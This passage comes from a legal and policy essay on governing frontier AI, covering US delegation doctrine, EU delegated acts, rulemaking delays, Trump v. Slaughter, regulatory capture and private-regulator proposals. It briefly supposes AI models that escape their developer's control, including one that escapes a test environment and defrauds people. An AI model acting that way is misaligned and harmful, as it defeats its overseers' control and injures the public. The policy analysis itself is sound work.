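This clause solves the *Loper Bright* problem, since Congress has plainly told the agency to decide. The Supreme Court has accepted "public interest" as an intelligible principle before, notably for broadcasting licences in 1943, but it read those words alongside the rest of a detailed statute. Here the agency could stop releases with little besides those words to guide it. It would probably succeed with the hacking model, because Congress obviously had that kind of danger in mind. If it later designated every chatbot in the country, a court could well find that Congress had never clearly authorised anything so large. The clause also lets officials single out a company they dislike.

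The third draft gives express power with criteria:

> "Covered model" means a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Agency may by rule change this number, or add or substitute another measure of capability, to cover all and only the models that could give substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction or a major cyberattack, or could escape their developer's control. It must consider test results, the cost of compliance, and whether models already in wide use pose the same danger. All duties and powers in this Act, including the power to delay a release, apply to every covered model.

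This version should do best under all three doctrines. "Those models, and only those" works like "sufficient" in the FCC's statute, because it specifies both whom the agency should include and where it should stop. The last sentence answers the major questions objection by stating what follows from coverage. The developer could still raise a factual dispute by arguing that the evidence doesn't show a danger.

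Without the words "or add or substitute another measure", the agency could only lower the number of operations, and a threshold low enough to catch the hacking model would also catch a great many harmless ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical agency that tries to switch to a capability test after ten years of using a computing threshold, and warns that a sceptical court might not find the original grant of authority clear enough. Congress can easily reduce that risk by including a few extra words in the original statute.

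### Delegation in the European Union

The EU's treaties define delegated power more clearly. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can let the Commission supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" through delegated acts. The law must specify the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can reserve the right to block a delegated act or revoke the power.

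Article 291 covers implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying EU law without changing it. National governments supervise these acts through committees, and under the stricter procedure a large enough majority of governments can reject an act. The AI Act uses delegated acts to change the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and implementing acts for matters such as the detailed procedure for fining model providers.

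Only the legislature can settle a law's essential elements. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled EU rules on intercepting boats at sea because they involved political choices and interference with fundamental rights that required legislation. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, so a new number is fairly safe from legal challenge. The Commission could not use the same power to regulate companies instead of models. *Radical Optionality* describes the focus on models as a weakness, because nobody can be sure when modifying an existing model creates a new one with its own duties. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines suggesting that a company which modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may read the Act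 differently.

The Meroni doctrine limits the powers that EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. It comes from a 1958 case about a scheme to even out scrap metal prices, which the Commission's predecessor had left two private-law bodies to run. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy. In *Romano* (1981), it added that a committee on social security could not adopt acts with the force of law.

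Lawyers wondered for decades how much this left for EU agencies. In 2014 the Court upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court rejected the United Kingdom's argument that the authority had too much discretion, because the legislation set precise conditions. The authority could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability crossed borders and national regulators had failed to deal with it, and a ban expired after three months unless the authority renewed it.

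The AI Office avoids most of this because it is part of the Commission. *Meroni* would matter if the EU moved the job to a separate agency, perhaps to protect it from political pressure. By analogy with short selling, the EU could probably let such an agency pause a release for three months after a specified kind of test result, but probably could not let it decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept.

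### Fourteen months to change a number

Caputo's example is an air-quality rule that took three years and drew 700,000 comments. It lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The EPA's explanation went far beyond the "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires. If an agency issued an AI rule today after three years of work, it would have started before OpenAI released o1.

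Most binding federal rules go through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. For significant rules, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the text before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is. Mark and Scher put each review at up to 90 days and the comment period at 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule.

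The table estimates how long it would take to change a computing threshold if nothing went wrong. The drafting and revision times are assumptions, and the European column follows the AI Act's procedure for delegated acts.

| Stage | US agency rule | EU delegated act |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the change | 60 days | 60 days, including talks with national experts |
| First outside review | 90 days, by OIRA | None |
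| Public comment | 60 days | 28 days |
| Revise the draft | 90 days, including answers to comments | 30 days |
| Final outside review | 90 days, by OIRA | Three months, by Parliament and Council |
| Wait before it takes effect | 30 days | 20 days |
| Total | 420 days | About 230 days |

The American total of 14 months is a low estimate. Van Arsdale and Frazier report averages of a year and a half at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration, though a small change to a definition might go faster. The European total could also be higher, because Parliament or the Council can extend its review by another three months, and the Commission may spend far longer than 60 days on a draft. But the Commission doesn't have to write a detailed answer to the comments that could later decide a lawsuit.

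The Commission can act faster against a single dangerous model by designating it individually than by changing the threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

American agencies face a further delay when they want information, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this process can take up to 208 days, but their total omits the last 60-day review, and the steps they list add up to 268. An agency can do some of this work while it is making the rule, so the two delays overlap. The regulations under the Act presume that questions sent to most of an industry reach at least ten companies, so the requirement may cover frontier AI even though Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

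### When an agency can skip the comments

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", meaning the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Rules on military or foreign affairs are also exempt. Some AI rules might qualify for this exemption, but an agency would struggle to justify it for every reporting requirement.

Agencies often use the good cause exception. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office that agencies issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. Courts say they interpret the exception narrowly, but their rulings are hard to predict. A federal appeals court accepted it for rules issued in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks, that revoked the licences of pilots who posed a security risk. But in 2022 a district judge struck down the Centers for Disease Control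 and Prevention's mask mandate for public transport, partly because the agency had not justified skipping public comment.

In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a court struck down a rule that the EPA had issued without prior comment. The rule let manufacturers sell truck engines that exceeded pollution limits if they paid a penalty. In practice it helped one company, Navistar, whose engines didn't meet the limits. Navistar's competitors sued, and the court saw no emergency beyond Navistar's own business problem. The AI industry has few companies, and an agency that changed a threshold without prior comment should expect a similar lawsuit if only one developer benefited.

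The good cause exception works best when the agency can show that waiting would defeat the statute's purpose. Van Arsdale and Frazier write that one agency relied on the exception for decades to set weekly limits on crop sales, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market more than a month ahead. An AI agency could make a similar argument about a sudden jump in AI models' hacking ability. It would have more trouble arguing that AI progress in general is an emergency, since that argument would excuse it from ever asking for comments.

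An agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments, only if it has good cause or permission from Congress. The agency should then revise the rule in light of the comments, but it has little reason to hurry once the rule is in force.

Guidance is the fastest option because an agency can publish its reading of a statute, or its enforcement plans, without notice and comment. It could announce tomorrow that it considers the hacking model covered, and a cautious developer might comply. But the agency can't punish a developer merely for ignoring guidance, and after *Loper Bright* a court doesn't have to defer to the agency's reading. An agency also can't disguise a rule as guidance. In 2000 a federal appeals court set aside EPA guidance on monitoring pollution because the agency was treating it as binding.

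Referring to an outside technical standard doesn't save much time either. A federal regulation must name a particular version of the standard, so the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt each new version. Congress can adopt future versions in advance, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. But this gives power to whoever writes the standard.

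### How to write a faster statute

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from the APA's procedures, OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress could do this because a later statute can change all three. But a blanket exemption would also cover decisions that are not urgent, such as what a licence application must contain. Congress can get most of the same speed by deciding in advance which changes should be quick.

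The most valuable step is to put the criteria in the statute and leave the numbers to the agency, as the third draft clause does. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 did this only partly. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computing threshold, and the old number would have stayed in force until it did, which sensibly avoided a gap if the agency was late. But the agency could not have changed the bill's other test, a minimum training cost of $100 million. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. *Radical Optionality* notes that the final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments. Even so, the cost test would have excluded a similar model, however far the agency lowered the computing threshold.

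Agencies also put things off, and scheduled reviews help with that. A statute could require the agency to review the threshold every six months and publish its reasons even if it changed nothing. Developers would then know when to expect a change and could prepare their evidence. A deadline alone doesn't excuse an agency from taking comments, so Congress should also set a short comment period, perhaps 21 days, and waive OIRA review for these updates. A small staff with two reviews a year may just copy the previous one.

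Agencies can also debate rules before they are needed. *Radical Optionality* recommends if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. An agency could spend a year consulting on extra security duties for any model that can take over a defended network, and the duties would apply as soon as a model showed it could. If-then rules only work for dangers that someone has foreseen.

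Sunset clauses, under which a rule expires on a set date, are more doubtful. They remove outdated rules, but they also let a company escape a rule it dislikes by delaying the replacement. The AI Act uses a weaker version for the Commission's power to change the threshold, which lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Sunset clauses suit emergency measures better than basic definitions, because an emergency measure should be hard to keep.

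A temporary rule that takes effect before public comment is the best way to deal with surprises like the hacking model. Congress could let the agency add a type of model to those it regulates immediately, then take comments for 30 days. The rule would expire after 180 days unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a permanent rule, a deadline that ordinary interim rules lack.

New duties also need transition periods. A developer may be months into a training run when the threshold changes, and it can't easily rebuild its security halfway through. But it can file a report within days, so reporting duties could start immediately and more demanding ones after about 90 days. A longer delay would encourage developers to rush out models before the duties took effect.

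### What speed costs

One objection to taking comments only after a rule takes effect is that people outside the agency know things that officials don't. A developer might point out that a test gives the same score to a security tool and a weapon. A hospital might explain that its computers are much easier to attack than the test network. Once the rule is in effect, the agency has committed itself in public and may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

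It is less clear that notice and comment gives the general public much influence. Caputo argues that when an advocacy campaign produces a million form letters, the agency's lawyers still concentrate on the technical submissions from companies that might sue. That weakens the case for long comment periods, but not the case for consulting outsiders. An agency in a hurry could phone the hospital, a few independent evaluators and a developer's competitors, then publish what they said. Six such calls might do more to improve a threshold than another month of form letters would.

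It is harder to give developers certainty about which rules will apply. If the threshold can move every six months, large developers will assume that the law covers them, but a smaller company near the threshold may train a weaker model than it could have, to be sure of staying below it. Congress could limit this problem by capping how far the agency may move any numerical threshold in one step without full notice and comment.

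An agency can also use a fast procedure to remove models from the law's coverage as easily as to add them. An administration friendly to the industry could raise the threshold above every existing model in a few weeks, before anyone had time to object. The fast procedure should therefore be available only for adding models. To remove models, the agency would have to use ordinary notice and comment, and their developers would have to keep filing reports until that process ended.

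## Who should control the regulator?

A government can spare a developer without changing any regulatory thresholds by replacing the officials who apply them. Whether anyone stops it depends on whom those officials answer to. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a regulator that publishes thousands of pages is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless a forum can question it about them.

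### What each forum can detect

Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a hacking test, and an examiner asks the developer for 90 more. The developer replies that nobody was defending the simulated network. The examiner drops the request, and the model is released on time. The argument may have persuaded her, or she may hope to work for the company next year.

| Forum | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | What it can do |
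|---|---|---|---|
| President or minister | Departures from government policy; developers' complaints | Weak technical work that nobody complains about | Change priorities, often dismiss the regulator's head |
| Legislature | Missed deadlines, unspent money, public failures | Individual cases, which are mostly confidential | Hold hearings, change the budget or the law |
| Courts | Orders that exceed the law or lack evidence | Leniency, because a satisfied developer doesn't sue | Cancel an order |
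| Public auditors | Patterns across many files | Whether a particular test was any good | Publish findings and recommendations |
| Expert panel | Poor tests and unsupported conclusions | Anything the regulator or developer withholds | Advise and warn |
| The public and press | Accidents, leaks, former employees' accounts | Near misses | Protest, campaign and vote |

Most of these forums would never hear that the examiner dropped the request. The people the model might harm don't know about it, and an American court would probably dismiss their case because they couldn't show an injury. Ministers hear from companies the regulator has delayed, but rarely from people it has failed to protect. An auditor might notice that this examiner dropped more requests than her colleagues, but only an expert with access to the test logs could tell whether she was right to drop them.

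Leniency is therefore much harder to detect than harshness. Outside experts can look for it cheaply by reviewing a random sample of closed inquiries, including those that led to no action. If examiners close 200 inquiries a year and handle one in ten badly, a sample of 20 will include at least one of those 89% of the time.

Technical experts mainly help overseers understand a decision. Putting a president in charge makes it easier to know whom to blame. The US Supreme Court has now made presidential control the rule for most federal regulators.

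### Trump v. Slaughter

For over a century, Congress often gave sensitive regulatory work to boards whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five seats, with staggered seven-year terms and no more than three members from one party. Its statute allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner.

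In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six of the nine justices held that the commissioners' protection from removal without cause was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

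Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The 1935 decision had avoided this conclusion on the ground that the FTC had no executive power. Roberts rejected that claim because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties. The same reasoning would apply to a federal AI regulator with similar powers, so Congress almost certainly couldn't protect its leaders from dismissal.

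The majority left some questions open, including the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because it resembles the early national banks, which presidents never fully controlled. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow and says it concerned the administration's failure to let her argue her case. According to Ballotpedia, the Court left open whether Trump could still remove her for cause. None of this helps an AI regulator much, because it doesn't resemble any eighteenth-century institution.

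Congress could probably set up an independent laboratory that tests AI models and reports to legislators. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and it distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to sue. But the Court also treated carrying out a statute against private parties as executive power, so the laboratory probably could not force a developer to hand over a model. It might have to rely on cooperation, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

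Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She argued that Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and that the Constitution's silence on removal left the choice to them. She also thought the majority exaggerated how independent these agencies were. The president already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their work. The agency's priorities had also changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

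She warned that other safeguards depend on protection from removal. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every member from the other party, cut short any fixed term, and reduce a board to its chair. When she wrote, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

The ruling may also affect staff below the agency head. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, though the Court did not decide this. Separately, Caputo notes that in 2026 the administration created a category of career posts whose holders it can dismiss at will, without the usual procedures and appeals. For an AI regulator, protecting evaluators from dismissal might matter more than protecting the head. If a new head overrules a worrying test result, others can still find it in the files, but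 evaluators who fear losing their jobs may never record such a result at all.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools Congress still has. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and Congress could require confirmation for some lower officials too. Congress can also prescribe procedures that bind whoever holds office. For example, a statute could require written test evidence before any order to delay a model, and that requirement would still apply if the president replaced the regulator's head.

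Congress can also require the head of an AI regulator to have experience in model evaluation or security. This would rule out some loyalists, though a president could probably find a qualified one or install an acting head for a while.

Boards are still useful because several members are harder to pressure quietly than one. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. If a five-member board needed four votes to act, the president's three appointees would need support from the minority party. But if the president fired both minority members, the remaining three could not act, and a president who disliked the law might welcome that. Congress could limit the damage by imposing basic duties, such as reporting incidents and keeping test logs, directly on developers, so that those duties would continue while the board could not act.

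Separate funding has a similar weakness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director told the Fed that it would take no money for the next quarter.

Reporting duties are harder to evade if they don't depend on the goodwill of the regulator's head. Congress could require the regulator to send it a confidential quarterly list of serious test results, staff recommendations and final decisions. If the head kept overruling the evaluators in favour of one company, a congressional committee could see the pattern and summon the head. The committee would need a few technical staff of its own to ask good questions.

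Congress should also be careful about which powers it grants. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether legislators would have given agencies so much power if they had known that presidents would control it. Congress may need enough votes to override a veto to take a power back. When the Supreme Court finds a removal protection invalid, it has tended to strike down only the protection and leave the agency's powers in place. Anyone drafting a federal AI law should therefore assume that a president they distrust will eventually hold every power it grants.

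States have more freedom, because the ruling concerns the federal Constitution. New York already divides control between DIGIT, which sits in a department under the governor, and the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately. A governor could weaken DIGIT but could not stop the Attorney General, who would then have less evidence, from suing.

### Europe's AI Office

The AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the European Commission, although the office looks like an independent agency from the outside. Under the EU treaties, commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. These rules give the office some distance from national governments but don't protect its staff from the commissioners above them.

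Besides enforcing the AI Act, the Commission promotes the European AI industry and conducts relations with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents while seeking a global agreement on AI. A commissioner could be tempted to postpone a fine until after a summit. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

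Three bodies advise on the Act. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the advisory forum brings together industry, civil society and academics. The scientific panel is the most relevant to frontier models. It can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. In 2025 the Commission set out to recruit 60 members for the panel, who must be independent of AI providers.

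The Commission chooses the panel's members, and Marcelin describes the panel's job as advising and supporting the AI Office. This makes the panel a weak forum in Bovens's sense, with no clear right to make the office explain why it ignored an alert. The EU could fix this quite easily by requiring the office to answer every alert in writing within, say, 15 days, and to send confidential copies of the alert and its reply to a parliamentary committee.

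Campaign groups and researchers say in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Reliance on these declarations also limits oversight of the AI Office, because overseers who question the office can learn only what it knows. If a developer reports only its better test score, the panel and Parliament will both receive the wrong number.

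### Independence or political control?

The usual argument for independence is that experts make better decisions when they can plan over several years and don't fear dismissal for an unwelcome finding. Caputo cites work by Nicholas Bednar on the correlation between agencies' independence and their capability. The correlation gives the argument some support but doesn't prove it, since Congress may have given independence to the same agencies it staffed and funded generously.

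Preventing favouritism seems a better argument in this field. Sotomayor wrote that some decisions shouldn't depend on "who is disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". Some AI executives know the president personally, and critics have alleged favouritism in the federal government's treatment of developers in 2026. Even a fair decision will look suspicious if the official who made it could have lost their job for deciding otherwise.

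Supporters of political control reply that somebody has to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and that experts have no special right to do so. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, from a group that filed a brief on Trump's side, argues that accountability requires the power to remove officials. Roberts similarly wrote that when officials use power badly, voters should know "whom to fire". He also doubted that independent agencies escape politics, because they may become more obedient to Congress instead.

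Gorsuch supplied a good example from the 1935 case. William Humphrey, the commissioner whom Roosevelt fired, was not neutral, even though the law protected him from the president. He was a former congressman with close links to lumber companies in the Northwest, which the FTC had recently embarrassed with an investigation.

Still, knowing whom to blame doesn't help voters if they never learn about the mistake. They choose a president based on the economy, immigration and many other issues, and the examiner's dropped request will not decide an election. Political control works best for broad and visible choices, such as whether to accept slower AI development in exchange for lower risk, and works badly for deciding whether a particular developer's test was good enough.

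Under the Commons committee's plan for Britain, ministers would decide what risks society should accept and a separate regulator would enforce the result. This division seems sensible. Ministers should set the level of acceptable risk in a public, general instruction, and should not be able to dismiss the regulator's leaders easily. In the United States, Congress can't protect the officials in charge from dismissal, but it could require the regulator to record any White House instruction about a named developer and send it to a congressional committee. A president might claim that such communications are confidential, and it is unclear how far a court would agree.

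### How companies capture a regulator

The industry can still capture a regulator that is independent of politicians. Capture can happen through money and careers, or because officials gradually come to see things as the companies do, and outright bribery is probably the smallest part of the problem.

Developers want to hire evaluators who can find flaws in frontier models. Research on other industries gives mixed evidence about whether the prospect of such jobs makes officials lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. That fits badly with the idea that officials earn job offers by being lenient, and suggests that banks pay for people who understand tough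 rules.

Lucca and his co-authors also found that regulators lost more staff during booms, and that better-educated staff left sooner. This is worrying for AI regulators because AI is booming. If a team's 12 examiners stay for two years on average, an average of six will leave each year, and the developer's own staff may be the only people at a meeting who remember why the regulator asked for something.

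The legal scholar James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when officials adopt an industry's view because they identify with its people, admire their status or belong to the same social networks. A commission of Japan's parliament blamed the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. In AI, evaluators and developers' safety staff often come from the same universities and go to the same conferences. An examiner may sincerely believe that a company is more responsible than its competitors, and so be reluctant to slow it down.

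Understaffing makes officials more dependent on the companies they regulate. The AI Office has 38 safety staff. Even if they supervised only five developers, there would be fewer than eight people for each, about half the size of the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks.

### Which remedies are worth their cost?

Industry fees can pay for more staff without an annual budget fight, but they can make a regulator dependent on its largest payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American regulator of savings banks, got between 12% and 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual in the years before that bank collapsed in 2008. Savings banks could also switch to another regulator and take their fees with them. If five AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally, each would pay 20%. Fees should therefore be compulsory and follow a fixed formula. A reserve fund covering a year's costs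 would help the regulator avoid immediate job cuts if a developer left or closed.

Some of the money should go toward salaries. Congress exempted several banking agencies from the ordinary federal pay scale in 1989, and it could do the same for AI evaluators.

Cooling-off periods are useful in moderation. Senior American bank examiners must generally wait a year before working for a bank they have recently examined. Wills suggests several years for AI supervisors. That seems too long in a field where skills go out of date quickly, and it would discourage good people from joining the regulator. A paid one-year ban on working for a developer that the official had examined would remove the most obvious temptation and leave other jobs open.

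Wills also recommends moving supervisors between companies at least every five years. This would keep some supervisors from becoming loyal to a company through friendships with its staff, but it doesn't help if most examiners leave after two years. A better approach for AI might be to move one or two members of each team every year. The remaining members would remember the company's history, and the newcomers would ask why others had stopped worrying about a particular problem.

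The regulator should publish a register of its contacts with developers, including calls from executives to its leaders. The register need only list the date, participants and general subject, so it wouldn't have to reveal secrets about models. If a developer's chief executive phoned the regulator's head on Monday and an examiner dropped a request on Tuesday, a journalist or legislator could ask whether the two were connected. People could still avoid the register by talking at a party, but hiding a meeting that the law requires them to record is riskier than having one that needn't be recorded.

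The evidence for outside challenge is better than for most of these measures. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, which allowed Sumit Agarwal and colleagues to compare in 2014 how the two groups judged the same banks. They found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often. The differences seemed to come from state officials' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking.

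This suggests that having enough staff to form a second opinion may do more good than strictly limiting officials' later careers. For the largest developers, a separate team could repeat one important examination a year without seeing the first team's conclusions. The team should include people who have never worked for a developer and report disagreements to both the legislature and the regulator's head. It also needs its own budget line, because a head who has to cut costs will be tempted to cut this team first if it keeps finding mistakes.

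## Can private bodies do the regulator's work?

A regulator that can't hire enough examiners to provide a second opinion could let private firms do some of the examining. AI developers already pay outside specialists to look for dangerous abilities in their models. Three proposals would also let private bodies write the tests and decide who passes.

### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that officials know too little to write technical rules for frontier AI, but that leaving the details to industry lets companies decide how much risk everyone else bears. She proposes "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

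The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private companies would then apply for licences to turn that outcome into tests and working rules. Every developer would have to choose one of these licensed regulators, pay it and meet its requirements. The government would penalise a developer that had no regulator or fell out of good standing with the one it chose. It would also check whether each private regulator's methods achieved the outcome, and could suspend or cancel the licence if they didn't.

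Private regulators could respond differently to the hypothetical model that took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. One might require 100 attempts against a defended network, while a rival might rely on monitoring the model after release. The developer could compare their prices and methods, and Hadfield wants switching between them to be fairly easy. She doesn't describe how a developer that fails could appeal, so a legislature would have to add an appeals process.

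### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for inspection

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers who join are protected from some tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for wrongful injury or damage). Ball thinks these lawsuits are a bad way to deal with people who misuse AI. For comparison, fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first safety standards.

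Under his scheme, a government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its annual audits would get a certificate. While the certificate lasted, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The protection wouldn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped from a developer's test environment and defrauded people, the victims could still sue.

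A private body could withdraw a certificate from a developer that broke its standards. If the body itself was negligent, the commission could cancel its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this threat would keep developers away from lenient certifiers. He admits that cancelling a licence is a blunt instrument, and officials might hesitate to do it because it would expose careful companies to lawsuits along with careless ones.

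### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American securities brokers. It is a private non-profit corporation, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, fund it and follow its rules. FINRA writes those rules, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and can fine, suspend or expel its members. A broker can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

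Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, names Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick among those drawn to a FINRA-like body for AI. The body would examine frontier models before release and monitor them afterwards.

| | Regulatory markets (Hadfield) | Private governance (Ball) | FINRA for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
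| Who sets the aim? | The government | The legislature, which limits the scheme to injury and loss of property | Congress and a supervising agency |
| Who writes the tests? | Competing licensed regulators | Competing licensed certifiers | One industry body, with the agency's approval |
| Who pays? | Every developer pays the regulator it chose | Developers that join | All members |
| Who punishes? | The government | The certifier withdraws protection, and courts hear any lawsuits | The industry body |
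| Who can appeal? | Not specified | Not specified | A member, to the agency and then a court |

With a single industry body, developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one, but a large member could dominate it. That is hard to do at FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. An AI version might have only five to ten, and each would know which proposed tests its next model was likely to fail and could oppose them.

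### Can private people hold public power?

Congress may delegate power to public agencies within fairly loose limits. Courts have been more suspicious when Congress gives power to private people, who may use it against their competitors.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including producers who had not agreed to them. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules had interests of their own.

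Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices. Modern disputes are mostly about how much control a government body needs for a scheme to resemble *Adkins* more than *Carter Coal*.

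Federal courts have disagreed over whether a private body can regulate horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of national rules on doping and track safety, under FTC oversight. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could reject a rule that conflicted with the statute but not one that was bad policy. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules. An appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the amended law in 2023. In 2024 the New Orleans court upheld the authority's rulemaking role but rejected its enforcement role, because it could investigate people and bring cases against them without the FTC's approval. An appeals court in St. Louis then agreed with the Cincinnati court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the New Orleans and St. Louis courts to reconsider their decisions.

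FINRA suffered a narrower defeat in November 2024, when an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion could put the firm out of business, and winning a later appeal would then be of little use. The court let FINRA's case against Alpine continue and didn't rule on FINRA's other powers.

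*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the case about the phone and internet subsidy fund, also involved private delegation. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the charge. The challengers argued that the company was really in control, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its estimates and makes the final decision.

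Morgan raises a separate objection on behalf of the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that has filed a court brief against FINRA. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. Nobody appointed FINRA's examiners and rule-writers in either way. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a similar body for AI would be too.

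None of the rulings above goes that far. One reply is that the clause covers only federal officers and FINRA's staff are private employees, but that argument makes the private-delegation cases more relevant.

A better reply to both objections is to leave the important decisions to a government agency with properly appointed leaders. The agency would need the power to approve, reject and rewrite the industry body's rules, and to decide appeals afresh. The Alpine case suggests that the timing of review also matters. If a FINRA-style body for AI delayed a model's release for 30 days and the agency took 60 days to hear the appeal, the developer would miss its launch date even if it won. An appointed official should therefore confirm any order to stop a release before it takes effect, or issue the order personally in an emergency.

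This would probably make the FINRA model lawful, though that remains uncertain while the lower courts disagree about enforcement. Reviewing the industry body's rules needn't be very slow. The SEC normally has 45 days to rule on a proposed FINRA rule and can extend that to 240, which is still faster than the 14 months estimated earlier for an ordinary agency rule. But the supervising agency would need its own experts, because a court may be satisfied that the agency could overrule the industry body even if nobody at the agency knows enough to do so.

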